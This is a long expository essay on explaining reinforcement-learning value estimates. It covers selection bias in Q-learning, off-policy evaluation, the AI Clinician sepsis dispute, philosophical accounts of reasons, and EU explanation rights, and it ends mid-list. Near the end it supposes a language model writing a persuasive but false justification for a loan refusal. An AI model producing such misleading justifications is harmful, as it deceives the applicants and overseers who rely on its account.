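| The reward measures what matters | Agreement between the reward and the outcomes people care about | The kinds of reward that decide the choice |

A network can be accurate on average over a month of deliveries and still be 2 points too high in one corridor. The operator can easily check for such an error by letting the robot deliver from similar states and averaging the returns. If single returns typically vary by 5 points, the average of 100 deliveries is typically within 0.5 of the true value, which is enough to tell 8 from 10.

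The alternatives matter because the best action may not be among the model's options. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that could decide only when to intubate patients in intensive care. It recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did, because it had learned to recognise patients who needed more care and intubation was the only care it could offer. When the researchers added fluids and drugs to its options, the overuse disappeared. An explanation of why the agent's value estimate was higher for intubation than for doing nothing would probably have listed signs of serious illness and looked sensible.

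An action's value also depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose the estimate of 10 for delivering is correct only if the robot goes straight back to its charger, but staff usually send it on another errand first, which loses 3 points. When they do, delivering is worth 7. Breaking the estimate down by time or event would show how much of it depends on recharging, but not what the staff will do.

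This premise is hard to meet in medicine, where a doctor makes each later decision. If doctors follow each recommendation with 90 percent probability, only about a quarter of hospital stays with 13 decisions will follow the policy throughout. Doctors can follow recommendations much less than 90 percent of the time. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on difficult cases in which doctors who saw a single recommendation chose it 26.8 percent of the time.

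Reward decomposition is most directly relevant to whether the reward measures what matters, because it shows which terms determined the choice. But it covers only the terms that the designer included. If the robot's reward has no term for frightening a child in the corridor, no breakdown of the estimate will include it.

### Why the chosen action tends to look better than it is

Even if a network's errors average zero, its estimates for the actions it recommends will tend to be too high. Suppose delivering and waiting are equally good, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The agent takes the action with the larger estimate, so the error that matters is the larger of the two:

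$$\max(e_1, e_2) = \frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} + \frac{|e_1 - e_2|}{2}$$

The first part averages zero. The difference $e_1 - e_2$ has standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, and the average size of a normal error with standard deviation $s$ is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The average error is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(e_1, e_2)\big] = \frac12 \cdot \sqrt2\,\sigma \cdot \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi} \approx 0.56\,\sigma$$

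If $\sigma$ is 2 points, the chosen action looks 1.1 points better than it is. With three equally good actions the excess is $0.85\sigma$, and with 25 it is about $1.97\sigma$. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and studied it in business decisions, where analysts rank projects by estimated value.

The excess shrinks as the true values move apart, which Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected an error in their simulations. It is 0.44σ when two actions' true values differ by σ, and only 0.06σ when they differ by 3σ. When two actions are equally good, choosing either does no harm, although the result still falls short of the estimate on average. Choices get worse when some estimates are noisier than others, because a very noisy estimate has a better chance of being the highest.

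Q-learning makes this selection in every training update, because the update's target uses the largest estimate in the next state. If two actions there are both worth 10, σ is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the target is too high by about 0.5 on average. Later updates pass the error back to earlier states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) reports substantial overestimation in some Atari games when a DQN agent learned this way.

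Double Q-learning uses one value function to select the next action and another to evaluate it:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q_2\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s', a')\big)$$

If the errors of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are independent, an error that raises an action's value under $Q_1$ doesn't also raise it under $Q_2$. Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks as Double DQN, where the current network selects the action and an older copy evaluates it. The two networks share much of their training, so their errors are not independent, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as partial. Even with better training, the finished agent still selects the action with the largest estimate.

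The most direct remedy is holdout evaluation, which estimates the value again from data not used to make the choice. One can use half of the robot's records to find which action looks better, and the other half to estimate that action's value. The second estimate is free of the selection effect. But both estimates are noisier because each uses fewer records, and a fault that affects all the records will affect both halves.

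Another remedy is an ensemble, a set of networks that start from different random weights or learn from different samples of the data. Suppose five networks estimate the value of delivering at 6, 8, 9, 11 and 16, and of waiting at 8.8, 8.9, 9, 9.1 and 9.2. The averages are still 10 and 9, but the standard deviations are 3.8 and 0.16. A cautious rule that subtracts one standard deviation from each average gives 6.2 for delivering and 8.8 for waiting, so the robot would wait. Disagreement among the networks is a useful warning, but agreement is less informative because networks that learn from the same faulty records can all make the same mistake.

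An interval shows how uncertain an estimate is, and for a choice between two actions it should be an interval for the difference in their values. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, delivering's lead of 1 point has a 95 percent interval from −1.8 to 3.8. This interval includes 0, so the estimates don't establish that delivering is better. If an action was picked as the best of many, the interval should be wider still, because the ordinary one doesn't account for the selection.

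Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and moves noisier estimates further. Suppose past experience suggests that actions like these are worth about 6, give or take 2. If the estimate of 10 for delivering also has an error of about 2, it moves halfway back, to 8. If the estimate of 9 for waiting has an error of only 0.5, it moves to 8.8, so waiting now has the higher estimate. The correction needs a reasonable prior expectation and a reliable measure of each error, and an attribution provides neither.

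### Estimating a policy's value from old records

Off-policy evaluation means estimating a new policy's value from records made under a different one, such as doctors' own treatment decisions. One family of methods, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the new policy:

$$\hat V = \frac1N \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n G_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

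Here $G_n$ is patient $n$'s return, and the weight $w_n$ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of choosing that patient's treatments. Suppose the robot's old policy delivered half the time, and the operator wants to know the value of always delivering. Each recorded delivery multiplies the weight by $1/0.5 = 2$, and any recorded wait reduces it to 0. With two decisions per record, a quarter of the records count, each with a weight of 4. With 13 decisions, only about one record in 8,000 counts.

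Weighted versions divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$, which makes the result much steadier but introduces some bias. All versions also require the recorded state to include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Doctors give sicker patients more treatment, and those patients die more often, so if the state omits some sign of severity, treatment will look more harmful than it is.

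### The AI Clinician

The best-known value estimates of this kind come from the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Every four hours, the system recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure.

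They built it from the records of a Boston hospital. A clustering program sorted patients' measurements into 750 states, and five dose levels for each of the two treatments gave 25 possible actions. They counted how often each action led from one state to another, and assigned a reward of 100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. They then used a standard algorithm to find the action with the highest value in each state from these counts and rewards.

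Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the AI Clinician and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its value. They sensibly guarded against the selection effect by testing that version on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. Weighted importance sampling gave the AI Clinician's policy a median estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' policy.

The claimed improvement is large when these values are converted into death rates. If a stay lasts 14 steps, about the average in the Boston data, and the discount factor is 0.99, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17 percent, close to the actual rate of 16.4 percent in the test hospitals. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to about 1 percent, and to below 8 percent even without discounting. By these estimates, adjusting two treatments would have prevented more than half of the deaths,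 although according to the 2018 paper, a decade or more of attempts to find new sepsis treatments had failed to reduce mortality.

Gottesman and colleagues had already described how such estimates go wrong, in a paper that three of the AI Clinician's designers co-wrote. They used similar records and a similar model, also with 750 states and 25 actions. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had received exactly the treatments the learned policy recommended. Those patients were not typical, because they stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy of always choosing the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

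One of the weighted estimators gave the highest value to a policy of never treating anybody. Only patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors counted towards that policy's value, and they were less ill to begin with.

The 2018 paper made its policy slightly random so that more records would count. The policy chose the recommended action 99 percent of the time and other actions 1 percent of the time. This gives every patient some weight, but often very little. If the 24 other actions share the 1 percent equally, one recorded action that differs from the recommended one makes the numerator of $w_n$ about 2,400 times smaller.

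Another piece of evidence for the AI Clinician was that patients died least often when their actual doses were close to its recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment. Doctors give large doses to the sickest patients, so patients whose actual doses are far from almost any modest recommendation die more often.

In a 2019 critique of the AI Clinician, Jeter and colleagues pointed out that giving no drugs often scored higher than the doctors' policy. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the no-drug estimate covers only the healthiest patients. They argued that the same bias can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. This shows that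 the AI Clinician doesn't simply favour withholding treatment, but not that the patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations were typical.

Komorowski and colleagues also reported that their model predicted a death rate of 22.47 percent under the doctors' policy, almost exactly the actual 22.5 percent. This is good evidence that the model is accurate for the treatments doctors usually gave, but little evidence that it is accurate for the recommended treatments, many of which were uncommon. In 237 of the 750 states, 5 percent or fewer of the recorded decisions matched the recommendation.

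Overestimation by selection is most dangerous for uncommon treatments. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises a 2019 criticism that common treatments for very ill patients have reliably low values, while rare ones can have high but noisy values. Suppose half of the patients in some state die whatever the treatment, and doctors have tried 24 rare treatments on five patients each. There is a 53 percent chance that at least one of those treatments had no deaths, and an algorithm that looks for the highest value will select it. The AI Clinician ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

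Komorowski and colleagues had stronger replies to other criticisms. Jeter and colleagues had tried to reproduce the results with a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so their attempt wasn't a fair test. Jeter and colleagues also suggested rewarding short-term goals such as blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments can improve such measures while worsening long-term survival, which is a good reason to use survival as the reward. They agreed that the AI Clinician was nowhere near ready for clinical use and needed clinical trials.

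### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

Later work has not settled the dispute, partly because it also relies on off-policy evaluation. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) reports that a second AI Clinician did better than the first by three off-policy estimates. But *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) points out that this reliance makes reliable benchmarks hard to obtain for newer systems too.

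Researchers have begun to run the original system in hospitals. According to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a first study showed its recommendations to off-duty doctors, and a second would run it at the bedside in four British intensive-care units. A protocol from Imperial College London describes a study in four units that aims to confirm that the software works reliably in real time. The trial directory DecenTrialz lists that study's status as unknown. Such studies can reveal technical faults and alarming recommendations, but they can't show that the value estimates are right unless patients receive the recommended treatments and somebody compares the outcomes.

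The system may also lack the data it needs in a new setting. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) describes an assessment of whether the AI Clinician could work in emergency departments, where fewer than 1 percent of patients had complete data by the sixth hour. The four-hour steps are also a concern. In simulations of a navigation task and of diabetes, *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) found that grouping data into fixed intervals made the learned policies perform significantly worse, and that standard off-policy evaluation could miss the decline.

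Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, tested similar methods on the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients. The agent's own action values gave estimates 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate value function to predict the returns of a fixed policy. One learned policy still seemed better than the doctors' under fitted Q-evaluation, by 0.0101 points ($p = 0.0002$). Rhee then subtracted from each patient's reward the part that a model could predict from the patient's condition before treatment. The advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant.

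This subtraction shouldn't change the true difference between two policies, because both start with the same patients and so lose the same number of points. The constant $c(x)$ cancels in the same way when a reward model compares two responses. The drop therefore suggests that the original estimate did not separate the severity of patients' strokes from the benefit of their treatment. Rhee's results concern a different disease and come from a single registry, so they don't refute the AI Clinician, but they show that a highly significant improvement can be an artefact of the evaluation. Rhee adds that the 2018 paper is one of three highly cited papers that don't report fitted Q-evaluation.

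Sivaraman and colleagues show why an average isn't enough to support a decision about one patient. They evaluated a different sepsis system on 6,928 patients. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated that its policy was 2.97 points better than the doctors' overall, but 2.98 points worse for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. The true difference for those patients could be zero, but the drop compared with other patients was statistically significant. In six complex cases, always following the system would have led to the treatment experts rated best in 31.8 percent of decisions, while unaided doctors chose it in 47.1 percent.

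### When an explanation exposes a false premise

A post-hoc explanation can reveal that an estimate is inaccurate, but it can't establish that the estimate is accurate. For example, when Gottesman and colleagues examined what the learned policies in their sepsis experiments recommended at different levels of severity, they found that the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients.

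This happened because most of the sickest patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records contained no similar patients who had gone without treatment, so no data contradicted the algorithm's high estimate for withholding it. A doctor would not need to know anything about importance sampling to see that the recommendation made no sense. Gottesman and colleagues found the fault by inspecting the policy as a whole, but an attribution for one patient could also have exposed it if it had shown that severity raised the estimated value of doing nothing. Examining influential transitions can uncover faults in individual records, such as the mistaken blood-pressure reading described earlier.

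A reassuring explanation is much weaker evidence. Rhee used SHAP to check that the model of patients' condition before treatment did not depend on the treatment itself, and found no treatment variables among its 20 most important inputs. But Rhee had left treatments out of the model's 743 inputs, so the check could have caught only a treatment variable included by mistake.

The 2018 paper on the AI Clinician included a similar check. Komorowski and colleagues trained separate models to predict when doctors and the AI Clinician would give each drug, and ranked the inputs by importance. They concluded that the AI Clinician relied mainly on sensible clinical measurements, though they later agreed that the method can't explain a recommendation for an individual patient. Even an entirely accurate ranking wouldn't show how many patients had received the treatments that the system recommended.

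## Can a post-hoc explanation supply the reasons for a decision?

A patient who asks why a hospital gave her one treatment rather than another may want to know what led to the choice, or whether it was right. A faithful explanation of a value estimate helps answer the first question. Philosophers disagree about how much it helps answer the second. European law gives people rights to an explanation, but it doesn't make entirely clear which question the explanation has to answer.

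### What moved the agent and what favours the act

In the philosophy of action, a *motivating reason* is what moved someone to act, and a *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of the act. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate the difference with John, who suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. This motivating reason explains his donation, and donating is an effective way to find out whether he is infected. But the normative reasons favour going to his doctor, who, as John knows, could test him without putting anyone who receives donated blood at risk.

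If the delivery robot has anything like a motivating reason, it is that its estimate for delivering, 10, is higher than its estimate for waiting, 9. The normative reasons for delivering are facts about the world, such as that somebody needs the parcel now. Some facts can be relevant in both ways. A full battery raises the estimate, and it is also a reason to set out, because it makes the robot less likely to end up stranded. But the battery's attribution of 6 measures how much the charge adds to the output, not how much weight it deserves in the decision, since in a badly trained network the colour of the walls could also have an attribution of 6.

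### Justification without explanation

Babic and colleagues argue that an explanation of a decision ought to give motivating reasons, and that post-hoc methods are supposed to supply these but can't. For example, the formula that LIME fits to one person's rejected loan application may be wrong for another person's, so Babic and colleagues regard it as a rationalisation. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, Babic compared such explanations at a 2022 panel to a court clerk's claim that a judge denied a prisoner parole because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt.

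The criticism applies more to LIME than to some other methods. A counterfactual needs no simplified formula, and anyone who can run the model can confirm that the robot would wait if it had less than half a charge. However, that fact has no bearing on whether the robot ought to wait.

On this view, a justification needs only normative reasons, which people can give without knowing how the model works. Babic and colleagues imagine an algorithm that ranks 100 patients for a limited supply of kidneys. Fifty are Black, in their twenties and in good health, and the other fifty are white, in their fifties and in poor health. The algorithm puts all the white patients first, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Listing the inputs that lowered his position wouldn't make the ranking fair. To justify the ranking, the hospital would have to discuss how badly each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant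 is to succeed and how long the patient would probably live afterwards. It might also hold that race must never count, whatever the consequences.

They find it hard to see how Tom's position could be justified, though they accept that a fair procedure might justify an unequal result. For example, a lottery could be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency, but hardly for organs in ordinary circumstances.

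The example also raises a problem for their view. Poor health can mean a greater need for a kidney as well as a lower chance of success. This exact queue could come from a rule that puts the greatest need first or from one that puts white patients first. Most people would think it matters which rule the algorithm follows, but the list of positions doesn't show which it is. The hospital could find out by changing a patient's race in the data and running the algorithm again, which would give a counterfactual post-hoc explanation.

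Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model nobody can explain, as long as it is reliable and justifiable. They compare such a model to paracetamol, which doctors have trusted for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. Clinical trials and regulators support that trust. They also argue that understanding is not enough for trust. Anyone who understood the simple, transparent algorithm for organ queues in their example would trust it less because, although it weighs all the right factors, it gives a patient who drives a red sports car a one-tenth lower chance of a fair placement.

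This is a good argument against treating transparency as sufficient, but it also shows how useful an explanation can be. Suppose one patient in 500 drives a red sports car. A review of 5,000 placements would include about ten such patients, and the rule would have wronged roughly one of them. A check of the overall results would almost certainly miss that patient, but a faithful explanation of the placement would mention the car.

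Their legal analogy has a similar limit. An American appeals court reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and doesn't try to find out what really moved the judge, though Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would be an exception. A value network also differs from a judge, who has at least written an opinion applying the law to the case. The network has written nothing, so somebody else has to give the reasons and answer for them.

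### A forecast is not yet a decision

Placing Tom in the queue is a decision about who gets a kidney. Babic and colleagues contrast this with a network's prediction of when a patient will die. The main ethical question about that prediction is whether to tell the patient, and an explanation of the prediction doesn't answer it.

A value estimate is closer to the mortality prediction. It can be accurate or inaccurate, and the reasons to believe it are evidence, such as the returns that followed similar estimates. Moral argument can't make it more accurate. When a model is required to be reliable and justifiable, reliability therefore matters most for the estimate itself, and justification concerns what people do with it.

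A value estimate, unlike a mortality prediction, depends on somebody's earlier decision about what counts as good. The AI Clinician's designers, for example, chose to reward only survival, giving no weight to pain or disability. A hospital can be asked to justify that choice before it acts on any estimate, and Babic and colleagues' kind of moral reasoning applies directly to the choice.

If the estimate is accurate and the reward measures the right things, the estimate can be part of a justification. "Delivering is likely to bring more of what we want than waiting" is a normative reason to deliver. The attributions don't add another normative reason. At most, they help someone check whether this one is sound.

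### Can a model have reasons?

Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* takes a more favourable view of post-hoc explanation. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means treating a system as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and desires whenever this makes its behaviour easier to predict. For example, we can explain why a chess computer moved its knight by saying that it "wants" to win and ranked that move above all the others. Someone who knows chess can then judge whether the move was good.

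Zerilli argues that an explanation is often good enough for assessing a decision if it is brief and lets people predict the system's behaviour much better than chance, even if it doesn't describe the system's inner workings. We don't ask for more from people in the same position. When a council bans tall buildings, it gives the two or three considerations that persuaded most members, and nobody expects an account of their brain activity. If a machine takes over a person's official role, the same standard should apply unless there is some special reason against it.

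He claims only that such explanations let someone with the relevant knowledge judge a decision, not that they show the decision to be right. One of his examples is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. LIME revealed this, and since snow is not a feature of wolves, anyone could see that it was a bad reason for the classification.

Zerilli's account suits an agent that acts on value estimates better than it suits many other systems. He concedes that a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending has a rather trivial goal, since it merely reproduces the patterns it learned. The robot, like the chess computer, selects the action with the highest expected reward. The explanation "It delivers because it expects more from delivering" is brief, and people can use it to predict what the robot will do when the estimates change.

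Attributions do less well by Zerilli's standard. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some of them can be no better than guessing at predicting how a flexible model's output will change. A tested counterfactual, or a breakdown of the estimate by type of reward, has a stronger claim to meet the standard.

Zerilli accepts that in one kind of case a correct account of the model's "beliefs" is not enough. A model might learn that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover, probably because hospitals treat them more aggressively. An attribution would correctly show that asthma raised the predicted chance of recovery, but a doctor who therefore treated these patients less aggressively could kill them. To judge the prediction, the doctor has to know how the hospital treated the patients in the data. Value functions learned from medical records are especially prone to this problem because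 past treatment affected nearly every recorded outcome.

Baum and colleagues (2022), in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence*, defend explanations for a different purpose, ensuring that somebody can be held responsible. Suppose a recruiter rejects a job applicant on the recommendation of a system that was biased against her because of her race and gender. The developers may have been unable to foresee this particular result. If the recruiter couldn't know what the recommendation was based on, it seems unfair to blame him either. Baum and colleagues conclude that high-stakes decisions often need a human who makes the final choice and has an explanation of the recommendation, preferably in terms of reasons. They accept exceptions, such as self-driving cars that have no time to hand over control.

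This argument holds for a value estimate when the explanation shows something the person could act on. An operator who sees that the robot's estimate depends on a broken sensor, and lets the robot go anyway, is clearly to blame for the result. But if the network overestimates delivery for reasons that no attribution shows, the explanation gives the operator no better grounds for refusing, and it would be unfair to hold them more responsible because they had an explanation.

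Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies to Zerilli and to Baum and colleagues, arguing that post-hoc explanations fit neither of the two main accounts of explaining an action by the agent's reasons. On the first account, reasons are causes or dispositions inside the agent. The agent must treat something as counting in favour of the act, and it is unclear how the internal states of an opaque model could amount to that. On the second account, a reason explanation presents the decision in a good light from the agent's point of view. Whoever gives it should be able to answer further questions about why the agent thought something was worth doing, which assumes that the agent has recognisable concerns and beliefs.

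The robot example shows why this objection has some force. An attribution can show that the full battery added 6 points, but not why a full battery is good. An engineer could explain that a stranded robot delivers nothing. Reward decomposition explains a little more, because it can show that extra income outweighed extra risk. Even then, the concern for income and safety comes from the designer who wrote the reward, and the designer, rather than the method, can defend it.

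Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, defend talk of a system's practical reasons by arguing that people use these systems because they work so well. That success suggests that a model responds to something useful, but it doesn't show that the model treats anything as a reason. A thermostat also works well without having reasons. Graff recommends treating the output of post-hoc methods as causal explanations, and warns that calling them reasons may lead users to rely on them too much. An explanation of a value estimate loses very little if we follow this advice. "The estimate would fall to 2 with a flat battery" is just as useful to an operator whether or not anyone calls the battery the robot's reason.

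Another weakness of the comparison with human decision-makers is that people often hold themselves to the reasons they give for their decisions. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes on this ground the claim that people and machines are equally opaque. A manager who says she promotes staff for their sales figures is under some pressure to promote the next person with good figures. An explanation of a value estimate places no such constraint on the network, and the network's next update may make the explanation false.

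### Approximate explanations in science

Scientists often learn from models they know to be partly inaccurate. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that they can learn from approximate explanations in the same way. Oh's defence depends on distinguishing between understanding the model and understanding what it models. An explanation may describe the network poorly and still suggest something true about a disease, which researchers can then test. Oh calls this *mediated understanding*, because the explanation, existing knowledge and new evidence all come between the model and the conclusion. He also requires *bounded factivity*, which means that researchers should say where an explanation simplifies and claim truth only within those limits.

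His example is a study by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreatic tissue. Most research on the disease concentrates on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied more on two other kinds of cell and on nerve tissue. The explanations also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones. The researchers then measured the distances between islets and fat cells in micrometres and tested them statistically, allowing for age, sex and body mass index. The islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells.

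The measurements would support this finding even if the explanation that prompted them had been completely wrong about the network. The explanation was useful because it helped the researchers decide what to measure. Atrey and colleagues recommended using saliency maps in the same way, as a source of hypotheses.

Oh limits his defence to supervised learning for scientific discovery and sets aside reinforcement learning and ethical questions. His defence could extend to a value function if somebody can test the hypothesis that the explanation suggests. If an explanation suggests that the robot loses points in wet corridors, the operator can test this by sending it down some. With patients, a similar test may require a clinical trial. Scientists can also wait for evidence before judging a hypothesis, but a doctor has to choose a treatment now, and even waiting has consequences.

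In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues, against the philosopher Koskinen, that explainable AI can provide publicly acceptable reasons for an opaque system's outputs. Peters adds that some uncertainty is unavoidable even in science done entirely by people, because any conclusion from limited evidence could be wrong. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands certainty, but a decision-maker still needs to know how large the uncertainty is, and an attribution doesn't measure that.

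### When the explainer has something to gain

A bank that has refused a loan may prefer an explanation that discourages complaints to one that is accurate. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that post-hoc methods serve people poorly when the explainer's interests are opposed to theirs. The methods leave many choices open, and usually no single explanation is the correct one. The explainer can therefore choose whichever suits them, and the person affected has no way to show that it is wrong.

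Suppose a bank scores applicants by

$$S = 5a + 3z$$

where $a$ measures steady income and $z$ rates the applicant's neighbourhood, both from 0 to 1. It lends to anyone who scores at least 4. An applicant with $a = 0.4$ and $z = 0.2$ scores 2.6, so the bank refuses. The bank can explain the score by comparing it with that of a typical successful applicant, but it can choose which one:

| Reference | Its score | Share of income | Share of neighbourhood |
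|---|---|---|---|
| Successful applicants nationally (0.8, 0.8) | 6.4 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| Successful applicants from the same neighbourhood (0.8, 0.2) | 4.6 | −2.0 | 0 |

Both explanations are correct. A bank that would rather not discuss neighbourhoods will use the second.

The bank can also choose which counterfactual to report. The applicant would have got the loan with an income rating of 0.68, or with the same income and a neighbourhood rating of 0.67. If the bank mentions only the income, the applicant won't learn that living in a higher-rated neighbourhood would have been enough. This example has two inputs and a linear formula, on which all the standard methods agree once someone has chosen the reference. A neural network with hundreds of inputs gives the bank far more explanations to choose from.

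The computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez, speaking at the same 2022 panel as Babic, compared an explanation of one case to a snapshot of a small area that looks flat, even though the flat pieces may together form a mountain. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, this makes it hard to guarantee what process a model followed, especially when the parties are opponents.

Regulators could reduce the bank's freedom by prescribing the method and the reference, or by letting an independent examiner run the model. The examiner could then also test the model directly, for example by changing only the neighbourhood, and might not need the bank's explanation. Justifications have the same problem, because the bank would write those too. But an outsider can use a record of decisions to check some of the claims in a justification, such as equal approval rates across neighbourhoods, without seeing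 the model.

The objection applies when the explainer and the audience have opposing interests, as when a company explains its value estimates to customers, patients, or a regulator who could fine it. It doesn't apply to an engineer debugging her own robot, because she has no reason to deliberately mislead herself.

### What European law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The German credit agency SCHUFA only calculated the probability that people would repay, and banks made the lending decisions. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing such a probability can itself count as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

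In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court considered what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated the customer's creditworthiness too low. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach that result. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, because the explanation must be concise and easy to understand. It might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

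The judgment comes close to requiring a faithful counterfactual. The words "actually applied" rule out an appealing explanation that has nothing to do with the score, but they don't specify which of several true counterfactuals a company must give.

Two newer laws add to these rights. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, discusses both.

| | Article 86 of the AI Act | Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive |
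|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | People affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | Consumers whose credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data |
| What they can ask for | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision |
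| Important limit | Applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right | Covers consumer credit only |

Because of the limit on Article 86, Górski concludes that credit scoring falls under the directive instead. The directive also limits lenders to relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. An explanation can be checked against this rule. If an attribution shows that a score depended on an applicant's friends on social media, that is evidence that the lender broke the rule.

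The directive, as adopted in 2023, requires member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. Amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 86 may have little practical effect before then.

### Should the law require a justification?

Neither law defines "logic" or "main elements" precisely. Górski observes that an explanation of a credit score could be anything from a notice that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas. National courts have often required little disclosure. An appeal court in Amsterdam, for example, held that a company needed to disclose only the weights its system used across all cases, not those behind the individual result. The 2025 judgment seems to require more.

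Górski argues that the right to explanation should include a legal justification as well as a technical account. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge isn't expected to describe the brain activity behind a judgment, but must give reasons for it. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply say that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise set out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, and connect them in an argument that the applicant can understand and dispute.

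His evidence that technical explanations fail ordinary readers comes partly from lawyers, who were unsure how to interpret texts in which a program had highlighted the passages that most affected its classification. This is good evidence against sending raw attributions to applicants, but weaker evidence against a plain sentence such as "you would have got the loan with an income of £45,000", which post-hoc methods also produce.

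In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four purposes of the legal requirement to give reasons. The requirement makes officials decide more carefully, helps people challenge decisions, shows respect for the people involved as agents who can reason, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explanations of AI systems fail or are unsuitable for every purpose except the last. A judge who must write an opinion may change her mind while writing it, but a value network's output stays the same whether or not somebody explains it afterwards. The explanation still makes people more willing to accept the output, which is dangerous if the output is wrong.

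They are right about the effect on the network, but a duty to explain can still affect the people who build it. A bank that knows it must disclose the role of neighbourhoods may decide to leave them out. Explanations can also help applicants challenge a decision. Someone who learns that the refusal depended on a debt they repaid last year knows what to dispute. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, take a position between the two, accepting that explanations sometimes serve important purposes but arguing that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

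Górski's proposal addresses a real gap, since even a faithful explanation of a score doesn't show why the bank was entitled to rely on it. His method for producing the justifications is more doubtful. He thinks language models could write them from the facts of the case and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented claims. Babic and colleagues are sceptical of automating justification at all, because the facts a model learns from can't determine which moral principles should prevail.

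A language model could also mislead applicants by writing a lawful and persuasive justification for almost any refusal, including one that had a different cause. If the bank's letter cites the applicant's overdraft, which was not an input to the score, the applicant could pay off the overdraft, apply again and still score 2.6.

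## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

An explanation of the robot's estimate may be faithful and still make no difference to what the operator does. Researchers have tested the practical benefit by giving people a model's advice with and without an explanation. These experiments measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- trust: how useful or reliable people say the model is
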